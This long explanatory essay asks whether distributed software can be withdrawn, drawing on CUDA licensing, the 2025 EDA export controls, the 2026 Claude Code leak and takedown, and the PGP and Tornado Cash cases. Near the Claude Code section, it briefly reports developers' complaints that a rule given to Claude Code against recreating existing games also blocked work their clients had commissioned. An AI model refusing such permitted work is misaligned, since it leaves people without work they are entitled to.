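Nvidia began publishing the source of its kernel modules in 2022. It still offers a closed version for some older chips, but says that Blackwell and all later generations work only with the open modules. CUDA's user-space libraries are still closed, and they are the same files whichever modules a user installs. The modules must have exactly the same version number as the rest of the driver.

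Nouveau, an independent open driver written by volunteers, can't run CUDA, as an Nvidia representative confirmed in the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*. It also depends on Nvidia's firmware. Nvidia added 62 MB of this firmware to the public collection of Linux firmware, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. But the way a driver communicates with the firmware changes between versions, and when Linux 6.7 added support for it, the code worked with the files from Nvidia's 535 series of drivers, according to Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*. Outsiders can't replace the firmware with their own, because the chips accept only files that Nvidia has digitally signed.

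NCCL is the part that others could most easily keep developing. Anyone with CUDA installed can build it from source with one command, and Nvidia moved it to the Apache 2.0 licence in 2026, according to NVIDIA's *NCCL v2.29.7 Release*. AMD has already adapted it into RCCL, which does the same job for AMD's chips. A fork's maintainers would still have to learn its poorly documented internals.

Nvidia built its CUDA compiler on LLVM, an open-source compiler project. LLVM's own compiler can also turn CUDA code into PTX, but it needs files from Nvidia's toolkit to do so, and only Nvidia's tools turn PTX into machine code for current chips.

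### What the licence allows, and who already has copies

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) covers both the CUDA toolkit and the driver. It lets developers include certain files in their own applications, as long as the application does something substantial beyond what those files do. These files include the runtime, cuBLAS and the other mathematical libraries in the toolkit, the library at the core of the compiler, and the driver's main user-space library. They do not include cuDNN or NCCL, which Nvidia distributes under separate terms.

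A second, more permissive clause lets anyone copy and redistribute the parts that Nvidia designed exclusively for Linux, provided that they don't modify the files and that recipients use them under the same agreement. Debian probably relies on this clause to distribute the CUDA toolkit in its non-free section. It tells users that the package comes without source code and that they may not modify it.

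Python packages have spread CUDA much further. PyTorch's standard package for Linux depends on the runtime, cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL, which Nvidia uploads to PyPI. The usual installation of JAX for Nvidia chips also includes parts of the compiler. Every complete mirror of PyPI, including Tsinghua's, therefore has these files, and so does the cache of any company whose staff have installed PyTorch through it. The mirrors don't have the driver because PyPI doesn't carry it. Users get it from Nvidia or their Linux distribution.

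Unlike the Apache licence that covers DeepSpeed, Nvidia's agreement allows the owner to cancel it. Nvidia may do so if it decides to stop providing the software in a country, or if it alone judges that continued use is "no longer commercially viable". Users must then stop using CUDA and destroy their copies. Copies that they had already passed on under the agreement are unaffected, so ending Debian's permission would not by itself end the permission of people who had installed Debian's package.

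Nvidia would then have to enforce this. Under the agreement, disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, although Nvidia may seek urgent orders elsewhere. A multinational company that wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips would probably comply. A state laboratory in a country that Nvidia had cut off would have much less to lose, and that country's courts might not help Nvidia.

### If Nvidia stopped supplying CUDA

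Russia gives some idea of what a national cut-off might look like. Nvidia stopped selling products there in March 2022 and closed its Russian offices that October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's GeForce Now to Shutter in Russia Amid Quality Concerns*, but it still offered drivers. On 23 October 2024 users in Russia and Belarus could not download them, which caused alarm about new sanctions, but access returned the next day. www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) attributes the failure to a probable technical error, and Nvidia did not comment. During the failure, users could still get the drivers through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, according to Volokita (2024), in *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates*.

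Intel did block downloads in Russia on purpose, but had reopened them by January 2023, according to media reports collected in *Russia* (Alcorn, 2023). Neither company seems to have tried hard to keep its software out of the country, so these cases show only that a half-hearted block is easy to get around. A company that tried harder would still have to deal with the copies on PyPI's mirrors and in Debian.

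A cluster already training a model at the cut-off would keep training it. The standard driver and toolkit work without a licence key or any contact with Nvidia, so Nvidia could not turn them off remotely. The owner might be breaking the licence agreement, but the chips would work until they wore out.

**Reinstalling from an offline copy.** If a disk fails and an engineer has to set up the machine again without Nvidia's website, they need the driver's installer, the toolkit and the Python packages, which together fit on a USB stick. The installer already contains the user-space libraries, the firmware and a compiled version of the open kernel modules. The most likely problem is a newer version of Linux, whose internals may have changed so that the old modules no longer work with it. Because the modules are open source, an outsider can repair them and install everything else from Nvidia's file.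 The engineer could also keep the old version of Linux.

A laboratory that obtained a new generation of Nvidia chips after the cut-off would need a driver released for that generation. Old programs could adapt through PTX, but an old driver could not compile PTX for an unsupported chip and would lack the right firmware. If the cut-off covered one country, someone could bring in the driver from another, as they presumably did with the chips. If Nvidia stopped releasing drivers to everyone, nobody could use the new chips, because outsiders lack the documentation and signing keys to write a replacement. Nvidia would have no commercial reason to do this, so it would probably happen only under a government order.

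Nvidia regularly fixes security flaws in its drivers, some of which let an ordinary user take control of a whole machine, but the agreement does not oblige it to provide updates. After a cut-off, outsiders could fix flaws in the kernel modules but not in the closed libraries or the firmware. Unfixed flaws would be a far more serious problem for a cloud company that rents the same servers to strangers than for a laboratory with an isolated cluster.

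Another company can sometimes take over this work if Nvidia cooperates. Nvidia's 610 series of drivers will be the last to support Oracle's Solaris operating system, and *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* directs users to Oracle for further security updates. A government-imposed cut-off would probably forbid such an arrangement.

### Chip-design software in 2025

In 2025 the US tried a much more abrupt withdrawal of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which its owners control more tightly than Nvidia controls CUDA. Engineers use EDA programs to lay out a chip and check that it will work. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to the German company Siemens, together had 74 percent of the world market in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025).

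On 23 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wrote to Cadence and Siemens. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. The letters required the companies to have a licence to supply chip-design (EDA) software to anyone in China. Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had traditionally used such letters to restrict supplies to named organisations, not to a whole country. Software already installed in China was unaffected, but the suppliers could no longer provide updates, patches or other services.

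They complied within days. On 29 May a source at a Chinese chip-design company could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, according to Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). Synopsys's software was still available that day, but the company then told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders, according to an internal letter reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025). It also blocked Chinese customers from its support website, according to Taipei Times (2025).

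Licence keys make this kind of software much easier to withdraw than CUDA. A key is a small file from the supplier that the program checks before it will run, and it usually has an expiry date. Synopsys signs contracts for two to three and a half years but issues a new key each year. A customer that has a copy of the program can still lose the use of it when the key expires.

This has happened, though not because of the 2025 letters. The case in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* includes downloads by three companies that Cadence was no longer allowed to supply: Huawei, the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC and the Russian chip maker Mikron. Gaps in Cadence's systems let them go on downloading software between 2016 and 2021. Cadence never sent them the keys for most of it, so they could not use that software unless they could break the protection.

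A designer who wants a factory in Taiwan to make an advanced chip also needs current versions of the design tools and help with them. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard* names Xiaomi, which had just launched a 3-nanometre phone chip, among the companies affected.

The restrictions ended before they had their full effect. Synopsys had restarted some sales of hardware and ready-made chip designs by mid-June. On 2 July the bureau withdrew its letter to the company, according to Synopsys (2025), and by the next day Siemens' *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) announced that Chinese customers had full access again. The ban on Synopsys lasted 34 days, during which only about 9 percent of its yearly keys would have run out if they expire evenly through the year. The Chinese technology site Mydrivers, which TrendForce cites, expected customers to be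 able to use the tools at least until their contracts ended. That assumes Synopsys could have kept issuing the yearly keys, which a longer ban might well have prevented.

The effects on the supplier are easier to see. Synopsys reported revenue of $1.74 billion that quarter, below the $1.77 billion that analysts expected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025). Its shares fell by nearly 18.5 percent after the announcement. Reuters reports that the chief executive blamed deals that had fallen through, largely because the restrictions disrupted new chip projects in China. He also blamed problems at a major manufacturing customer. The part of the business that did badly was growing again a year later, according to Synopsys (2026).

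The brief ban helped China's own developers of chip-design tools, according to The Wire China. Li (2026) describes in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* how Empyrean, the largest of them, has since been buying companies to fill gaps in its products, such as placing a chip's components and routing the wires between them. In November 2026 Huawei linked tools from several Chinese developers into a working chain and tested it on an actual chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The ban doesn't fully explain this progress, because Huawei and its partners had been developing such tools since at least 2023. Chinese customers have not abandoned foreign suppliers. Synopsys was looking for Chinese AI laboratories to work with in October 2026, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计*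 (2026).

Nvidia's Grid software, which lets several users share one server's graphics cards, already needs a licence that customers renew. When Nvidia stopped renewing licences in Russia, the cards still worked, but a server with two of them could support only two people playing games at once, down from eight, according to Andreikovets in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*. Nvidia could add a similar check to future versions of CUDA, perhaps because a government required it, but not to the versions that people already have.

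### ROCm, CANN and PyTorch on other chips

A developer who lost CUDA could move to chips from another company. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, which includes a compiler, mathematical libraries and RCCL. Most of it is open source, and the main part of AMD's driver is part of Linux, although the firmware is closed. If AMD withdrew ROCm, others could therefore maintain the existing version for existing chips, which they could not do with most of CUDA.

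AMD made HIP, ROCm's programming language, closely resemble CUDA. For example, the command for reserving memory on the chip is "cudaMalloc" in CUDA and "hipMalloc" in HIP. A program can therefore translate much of the code by replacing names. A script in PyTorch does this each time someone builds the ROCm version, so AMD doesn't have to maintain a separate copy of all that code. Nvidia's agreement licenses the toolkit only for developing applications that run on Nvidia GPUs, and it forbids users to decompile the output of Nvidia's tools in order to run it on another company's chips. It doesn't stop programmers from rewriting their own source code in HIP.

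CANN does the same job as CUDA for Huawei's Ascend chips. It has its own driver, compiler, mathematical libraries and communication library, and programmers write new kernels for it in a language called Ascend C. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would open-source most of CANN.

PyTorch can support all these chips because it separates an operation from the code that carries it out. When a script multiplies two tables of numbers, PyTorch checks which device holds them and looks up the right code for that device. It uses cuBLAS for an Nvidia chip and AMD's counterpart for an AMD chip. PyTorch also reserves a place in this system for devices that its own developers don't support. Huawei uses it for torch_npu, an add-on that supplies Ascend versions of PyTorch's operations. A chip maker doesn't have to supply every operation, since PyTorch can run missing ones on the computer's main processor,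 but moving data back and forth makes a large training run impractically slow.

A training script that uses only PyTorch's own operations may need few changes to run on an AMD chip. PyTorch's ROCm version even accepts the name "cuda" for one. Code written directly in CUDA, such as fast versions of a language model's attention step, is harder to move. Somebody has to translate each piece, and a kernel tuned for Nvidia's memory may run slowly elsewhere even after a correct translation. New features also tend to reach Nvidia's chips first.

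The evidence on performance is mixed, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis published five months of tests on AMD's MI300X, which had more memory and computing power than Nvidia's H100 according to its specifications. The firm found so many faults in AMD's released software that it could not train models without AMD's help. In June 2025 AMD reported that eight of its newer MI325X chips adapted an existing language model up to 8 percent faster than eight of Nvidia's H200s in MLPerf, a standard industry test. In November 2025 the American start-up Zyphra announced that it had trained a language model from scratch on 1,024 MI300X chips. AMD's software had clearly improved, but Zyphra's training run was small compared with the largest ones on Nvidia chips.

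Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a language model of 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend chips, which shows that CANN can support a large run when Huawei's own engineers are in charge. Other companies have found it harder. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips that year but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. Huawei has had more than a year since then to improve CANN. Its developers have a strong incentive to do so because the US limits which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy and moved in November 2026 to stop them from using the restricted ones remotely, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

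Switching from CUDA would take most companies months, and they would have to change their code and buy new chips. AMD is also an American company, so a US order that stopped Nvidia from supplying CUDA could also stop AMD from supplying new versions of ROCm. Huawei's software would remain available, but only to people who could get Ascend chips.

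## The takedown of leaked Claude Code source in 2026

Nvidia let others redistribute parts of CUDA for years, so lawful copies are spread around the world. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had never allowed anyone to copy the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software. It published that code by mistake on 31 March 2026. Within about a day, it withdrew the file and sent a takedown notice, a copyright owner's formal demand that a host remove material, to GitHub, where copies were spreading. GitHub complied. These conditions were about as favorable as an owner trying to withdraw software could expect.

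### What leaked and how it spread

Claude Code runs on the user's computer. It gathers relevant files and instructions, sends them to one of Anthropic's models and carries out the steps the model chooses, such as editing a file or running a test. Anthropic distributes it through npm, the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI. Users normally get a compressed version that is very hard to read. To trace faults, programmers use a source map, a file that links the compressed code to the original.

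Anthropic shipped version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its source map still inside. Anyone could use this 59.8 MB file to reconstruct the original code, about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. It contained no model weights. Anthropic blamed "a release packaging issue caused by human error" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the release involved several manual steps and staff had got one of them wrong. A similar leak happened in February 2025, and Anthropic removed the exposed code then too.

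The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file on the morning of 31 March. By early the next day, a post linking to the code had more than 29 million views, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Claude's code* (2026), a reposted news summary. Within hours, people had put the code on GitHub, where others forked it. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a personal blog post, reports 41,500 forks. That is about five times the number of repositories GitHub later disabled, so it may include forks of other projects.

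Anthropic removed version 2.1.88 from npm and sent GitHub a takedown demand. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). That figure is the number of repositories, although some accounts, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, describe 8,100 takedown requests. GitHub processed only 2,661 takedown notices in all of 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*.

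Anthropic then withdrew most of its demand, limiting it to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Those 97 were about 1.2 percent of the repositories GitHub had disabled.

### How US takedown law works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, protects websites from liability for what their users upload, as long as they remove material when a copyright owner sends a proper notice. Without that protection, a single infringement could cost a host up to $150,000 in damages. GitHub therefore has a strong reason to comply and, by its own account, exercises little discretion beyond checking that a notice is complete. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* sets out the procedure:

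1. The owner checks that the material infringes its copyright, and that the law does not excuse the copying as fair use, then sends a notice under penalty of perjury.
2. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it covers only some files, GitHub gives the user about one business day to change or remove them.
3. GitHub publishes the notice with personal details removed.
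4. The user can answer with a counter-notice, which GitHub passes on to the owner.
5. Unless the owner shows within 10 to 14 days that it has gone to court, GitHub restores the repository.

No judge reviews a takedown claim before the material is removed. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, relays criticism that this lets owners remove material without evidence, and a proposal that they pay a refundable deposit with each notice. But a leak spreads in hours and a court order can take far longer, so if owners needed one first, those with good claims would often get it too late.

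The procedure has some protection against abuse. GitHub warns in its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* that an owner who knowingly makes a false claim may have to pay damages. An honest mistake probably doesn't count as a knowingly false claim, however many people it affects.

### Why lawful forks went down too

GitHub calls a repository and all its forks a network. It used to disable every fork automatically when it disabled the parent. In 2014 GitHub decided that this was unfair to people whose forks differed from the original, and announced in *A Better DMCA Process* that copyright owners would have to investigate and name each fork.

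That rule is hard to follow when people make new forks every minute, so the current policy has an exception. If a network has more than 100 repositories, the copyright owner may review a representative number of forks and swear that it believes all or most of them infringe as much as the parent. GitHub may then disable the entire network. Anthropic made this statement, according to PiunikaWeb, and GitHub acted on it.

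The network also contained legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, which has material such as documentation and examples. Daniel San's fork, for example, held only documentation, examples and "skills", which are written instructions for the tool. Theo, a developer known online as t3.gg, had forked the repository to suggest a change to one skill. Both lost access to their forks.

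The most likely explanation is that the leaked code had ended up in a fork of Anthropic's repository, so GitHub would have treated the leak and the harmless forks as one network. A reviewer who sampled only recent forks might have found the leaked files in every one and missed the older forks.

Cherny said the effect on lawful forks "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, called the episode abuse of the DMCA. Anthropic corrected the mistake within hours, according to Jenkins. The size of the mistake also drew attention, whereas the owner of a single wrongly disabled fork would normally have had to send a counter-notice and wait.

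GitHub has kept using the exception. On 24 November 2026, the game publisher Take-Two asked it to remove a project for running a leaked console version of Grand Theft Auto VI on PCs. GitHub disabled a network of 3,007 repositories, according to The Raytrace's *Take-Two asks GitHub to remove Grand Theft Auto VI PC project* (2026). Bulk requests like this probably account for much of GitHub's takedown total. In 2025, takedown notices affected 47,228 repositories on GitHub, nearly half of them in two months.

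### What the removal achieved

The takedown made the leaked files harder to find on GitHub and clearly warned companies not to use them. It did not remove copies people had already downloaded, because a takedown notice goes to the host and requires nothing of downloaders. According to a post on wshoffner.dev, copies also reached decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices. A personal blog is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible.

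A notice also could not recover the information in the code, which competitors could learn from without keeping any of the files. Developers had already worked out parts of Claude Code by studying the published program, and Anthropic had sent an earlier takedown notice over that work, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leak also revealed Anthropic's plans for future features and, as Jenkins explains, gave the first clear view of how the program assembles the context it gives to a model.

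### Claw-code

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used the leak to make a new program that became known as claw-code. According to the project's documentation on Mintlify, Jin began at 4 a.m. on 31 March and had converted the main features of Claude Code from TypeScript to Python before sunrise.

An AI system did most of the work. Jin directed it through oh-my-codex, a tool built on Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. One mode ran several agents in parallel to review the code, and another kept the agents working until the result passed their checks. Jin later produced a Rust version.

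Jin wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Slashdot (2026). That report places the rewrite after Anthropic's request to GitHub, but Jin dates it to the first hours after the leak. Jenkins supports the earlier date, describing a rush to prepare for a legal response that developers expected.

Claw-code quickly gained more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. Several accounts call it the fastest-growing repository in the site's history, but a post on GitHub's own blog, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026), describes a different project that way. Some of the early interest in claw-code may have been in the leak. The repository's current notice describes it as "now" centred on Python instead of the exposed TypeScript, which suggests that it held some of the leaked code at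 first.

Anthropic's notice covered direct copies, and claw-code was still online when Jenkins wrote about it on 30 April.

### Is the rewrite a copy?

Copyright protects the way a program is written, but others are free to use its underlying ideas and functions. Programmers who want to imitate a product without infringing therefore use a clean room, in which one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 US case, a company had found copied code in its product and assigned programmers who had not worked on the first version to rewrite it. The court found that the rewritten program did not infringe.

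Jin calls claw-code a clean-room rewrite too. But according to the project's README, reproduced in There's AI For That's *Claw Code*, a single session went from reading the original's structure to producing a working Python version. This is not a clean room in the usual sense, because nothing separated the reading from the writing. A defender could argue that separate AI agents did each part, but no court has decided whether that is enough.

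The case for claw-code is that its text is new. It is written in a different programming language, its developers say that independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in it, and much of what it took from Claude Code is the general design of an agent. US courts have also been fairly generous to programmers who copy code to make compatible products. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse about 11,500 lines of code so that programmers who knew Java could use that knowledge to write software for Android phones.

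Anthropic could answer that translating a work, including a program, into another language normally needs the owner's permission. A translation can follow the original's structure closely without sharing a line with it. Claw-code also competes with the product it imitates, and Jin worked from code that Anthropic had never meant to publish. Jenkins notes that the audits prove little without a direct comparison of the two programs. Anthropic seems to have a reasonable claim against the first version, which was made in one night with the original at hand, and a weaker one against later versions that developers have changed heavily.

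Anthropic would first have to show that it owns a copyright. Claude reportedly wrote around 90 percent of Claude Code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court held that the author of a copyrighted work must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The US Copyright Office refuses protection when a machine, rather than a person, determines the expressive parts of a work.

Anthropic still has some basis for a copyright claim. If the reports are right, people wrote about 50,000 of the 512,000 lines. Engineers also chose what to ask for, corrected the results and arranged the parts, and a court might treat Claude as their tool. The estimate that Claude wrote 90 percent of the code is rough, and nobody outside the company can tell which lines it covers. If a defendant challenged the claim, Anthropic would have to separate the human work from Claude's. An AI also wrote claw-code,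 so its makers might be unable to stop anyone from copying it.

Anthropic may have reasons not to take these questions to court. A ruling that AI-written code has no owner would weaken its claim to most of its software, and a ruling that AI rewrites infringe could cause legal trouble for its customers.

AI companies can also restrict the use of their own tools to rewrite software. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code a rule against recreating a specific existing game, even under another name. Developers complained that the rule also blocked work that clients had commissioned, according to *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026). Such a rule binds only the users of one company's tool, and Jin made claw-code with a competitor's tool.

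### youtube-dl and Yuzu

Claude Code's source was secret, but copyright owners and industry groups have also used the DMCA against open-source programs. The law forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, even with original code.

On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America used this rule against the video downloader youtube-dl. It objected that youtube-dl got past a protection on YouTube and that the program's tests used well-known songs. GitHub disabled the project and the forks listed in the notice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that youtube-dl read YouTube's pages much as a browser does. The developers removed the songs from the tests, and GitHub restored the project on 16 November. GitHub now has lawyers and engineers examine claims of this kind, leaves the code up if they can't decide, and offers affected developers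 free legal advice.

In February 2024, Nintendo sued the makers of Yuzu, an open-source emulator for playing Nintendo Switch games on a PC. Within about a week they agreed to pay $2.4 million and stop distributing it. Its licence allowed other developers who had the code to continue it, and forks soon appeared. The code host GitLab removed a prominent fork in March, and at the end of April GitHub disabled a network of 8,535 repositories at Nintendo's request. The original project has not come back. Some developers moved their forks to their own servers, so Yuzu's code stayed in use, but with fewer places to publish it.

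The outcomes probably differed more because of the lawsuit than because of the notices. The youtube-dl developers had support and could fix the part that caused the most trouble, while Yuzu's developers faced a wealthy company in court and their program's main purpose was in dispute.

### What differs for PyTorch

Anthropic used takedown notices against copies of the leaked code, but Meta could not do the same with PyTorch. A takedown notice has to identify unauthorised copying, and PyTorch's licence authorises copying. If Meta sent a notice anyway, any user could answer with a counter-notice quoting the licence, and Meta would have to sue within two weeks with a very weak case.

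An outsider could still cause a short interruption. If a company sent GitHub a takedown notice claiming that particular files in PyTorch contained its private code, the maintainers would have about a day to remove them. If it claimed the whole repository and swore that most forks infringed too, GitHub might disable thousands of copies at once, as it did with the lawful forks of Claude Code. Neither notice would affect clones or the packages on PyPI.

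Yuzu's licence gave permission to copy its code, but this did not protect it from Nintendo, which accused it of circumventing copy protection. PyTorch doesn't circumvent copy protection, so the same claim would fail against it, but a government could create a new legal ground for removal by banning the software. GitHub could then use its existing method to remove the official repository and its entire network of forks within hours, so the large number of forks on GitHub is a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

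Copies of PyTorch outside GitHub would be far harder to remove than copies of the leaked Claude Code source. The leaked source was public for about a day before GitHub acted, and anyone who kept it had reason to hide it. PyTorch has been public since 2017, so companies, universities and mirror operators have had years to copy it openly.

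## PGP and Tornado Cash: two US attempts to restrict published code

Meta could not use copyright to withdraw PyTorch, but a government can restrict software whatever its owner has allowed. The United States has done this twice to programs whose code was already public. In the 1990s it controlled encryption software as a weapon and investigated the programmer who wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email. In 2022 it put Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, on a sanctions list. The code remained available both times, but the controls greatly affected what people used.

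### PGP and the export of a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 the US government listed encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Officials held that putting such a program on the internet, where foreigners could download it, could count as an export.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") to give people with ordinary personal computers encryption that governments would struggle to break. The program scrambles each message with a random key, then scrambles that key with the recipient's public key, which anyone may know. Only the recipient's private key can unscramble the random key. Zimmermann hurried to finish because a Senate bill would have pressed communications companies to keep messages readable for the police. In June 1991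 he gave the program away, and friends and supporters posted it on bulletin boards and internet discussion groups. Copies soon left the country. Programmers in several countries then helped write version 2.0, which was released outside the United States in September 1992.

Customs investigators approached Zimmermann in early 1993, about 20 months after the release. A federal grand jury in California looked into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone and declined to give their reasons.

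Meanwhile Zimmermann and his supporters had found a gap in the rules. In 1994 the State Department had allowed unrestricted export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, but not of a disk containing code printed in it. MIT Press therefore published PGP's complete source code as a book in 1995. Two years later Zimmermann's company exported the code of a new version as printed volumes running to thousands of pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and compiled a working program, which they put on the internet for users outside the United States.

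The export rules thus had almost no effect on whether PGP existed. They also never forbade Americans to own it, use it or give it to each other. But Zimmermann faced three years of legal bills and the risk of prison for publishing it, and other programmers could see that.

### Is code speech?

Two academics challenged the export rules in court. They argued that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that a licence requirement is censorship in advance.

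Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote a small encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge in California agreed that source code is speech and that the licensing system violated the Constitution. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld that result two to one. The court then decided to rehear the case with more judges, which set the panel's opinion aside, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appeals ruling, though many programmers remember it as the case that settled the matter.

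Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. He lost in the trial court, which saw code mainly as functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that source code expresses ideas, at least to other programmers, and that the First Amendment therefore protects it. The court also said that the government may regulate what code does and that national security could justify doing so. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider the rules that had since replaced the old ones.

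In a third case, the Second Circuit in New York accepted in 2001 that code is speech but still upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post a program that unlocked DVDs or to link to copies elsewhere. The judges reasoned that the law behind the order was aimed at the program's function, not at the ideas in it.

An American law against publishing PyTorch's source code would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge, though the government might win. A law against large training runs would be much less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because running a program on ten thousand chips isn't much like publishing it. The law on trained weights is less settled. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections.

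### Weakened browsers

The export rules did far more to companies than to Zimmermann. A company that wanted quick permission to sell encryption abroad generally had to limit its keys to 40 bits. Netscape, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, came in an American version with 128-bit keys and an international version with 40-bit keys. The difference is larger than it sounds, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper has to try:

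2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys, and 2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at Inria in France, broke the encryption of one session from the international version of Netscape in about eight days, using some 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The same equipment would have needed around 10²⁴ years to break a 128-bit key. Many Americans also used the weaker international version because it was easier to download.

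The rules also moved work abroad. Two programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, the free encryption library that became OpenSSL, which much of the internet now relies on. Until 2002 Debian kept encryption packages on a separate server outside the United States, so that nobody would break American law by downloading them from an American machine.

The 1990s export rules continued to affect web security after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of that decade and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them. Breaking one such key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing.

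By then the government had long since given up the controls. In 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules, which still required licences. In January 2000 the department let companies sell strong consumer encryption to most of the world after a single review. People who published encryption source code only had to notify the government, which gave their code most of the freedom other published software already had. The court cases contributed to these changes, as did years of complaints from American companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors able to offer longer keys.

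### How Tornado Cash works

Payments on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, are public, so anyone who connects an address to a person can see that person's payments. Tornado Cash lets users move money to another address without revealing the connection between the two. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret code. Later the user presents the code and withdraws 1 ETH to a new address. If a thousand people have each deposited 1 ETH, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing whose deposit a given withdrawal came from, but if only one person has, the observer can be certain.

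The Tornado Cash pools are smart contracts, programs stored on Ethereum that run automatically when somebody sends them a request. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or delete the pools, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. About 7,500 computers store Ethereum's records, including these programs. The software is even harder to withdraw than a file on a website because it is already running as well as published.

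Criminals used Tornado Cash heavily. The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. A Dutch court later put the figure at over $2 billion, and American prosecutors put it at over $1 billion. Its users included the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

### The sanctions, and what they allowed

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added Tornado Cash to the list it normally uses for people, companies and foreign officials. The listing covered the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). The listing barred Americans from dealing with any of them.

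GitHub took down the project's source code and suspended two contributors' accounts, as EFF (2023) recounts. OFAC had not told it to do either. OFAC's order didn't distinguish between the running service, the organisation around it and the code, and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, apparently chose not to test which of them it covered. Within days, Dutch police also arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev.

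Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, had used the code in his teaching. He put a copy back on GitHub under his own name, and EFF represented him and wrote to OFAC about his case. On 13 September OFAC clarified that Americans could copy the code, put it online, teach it and print it in textbooks, "absent additional facts" (quoted in The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code*). Later that month GitHub restored the original repositories in read-only form.

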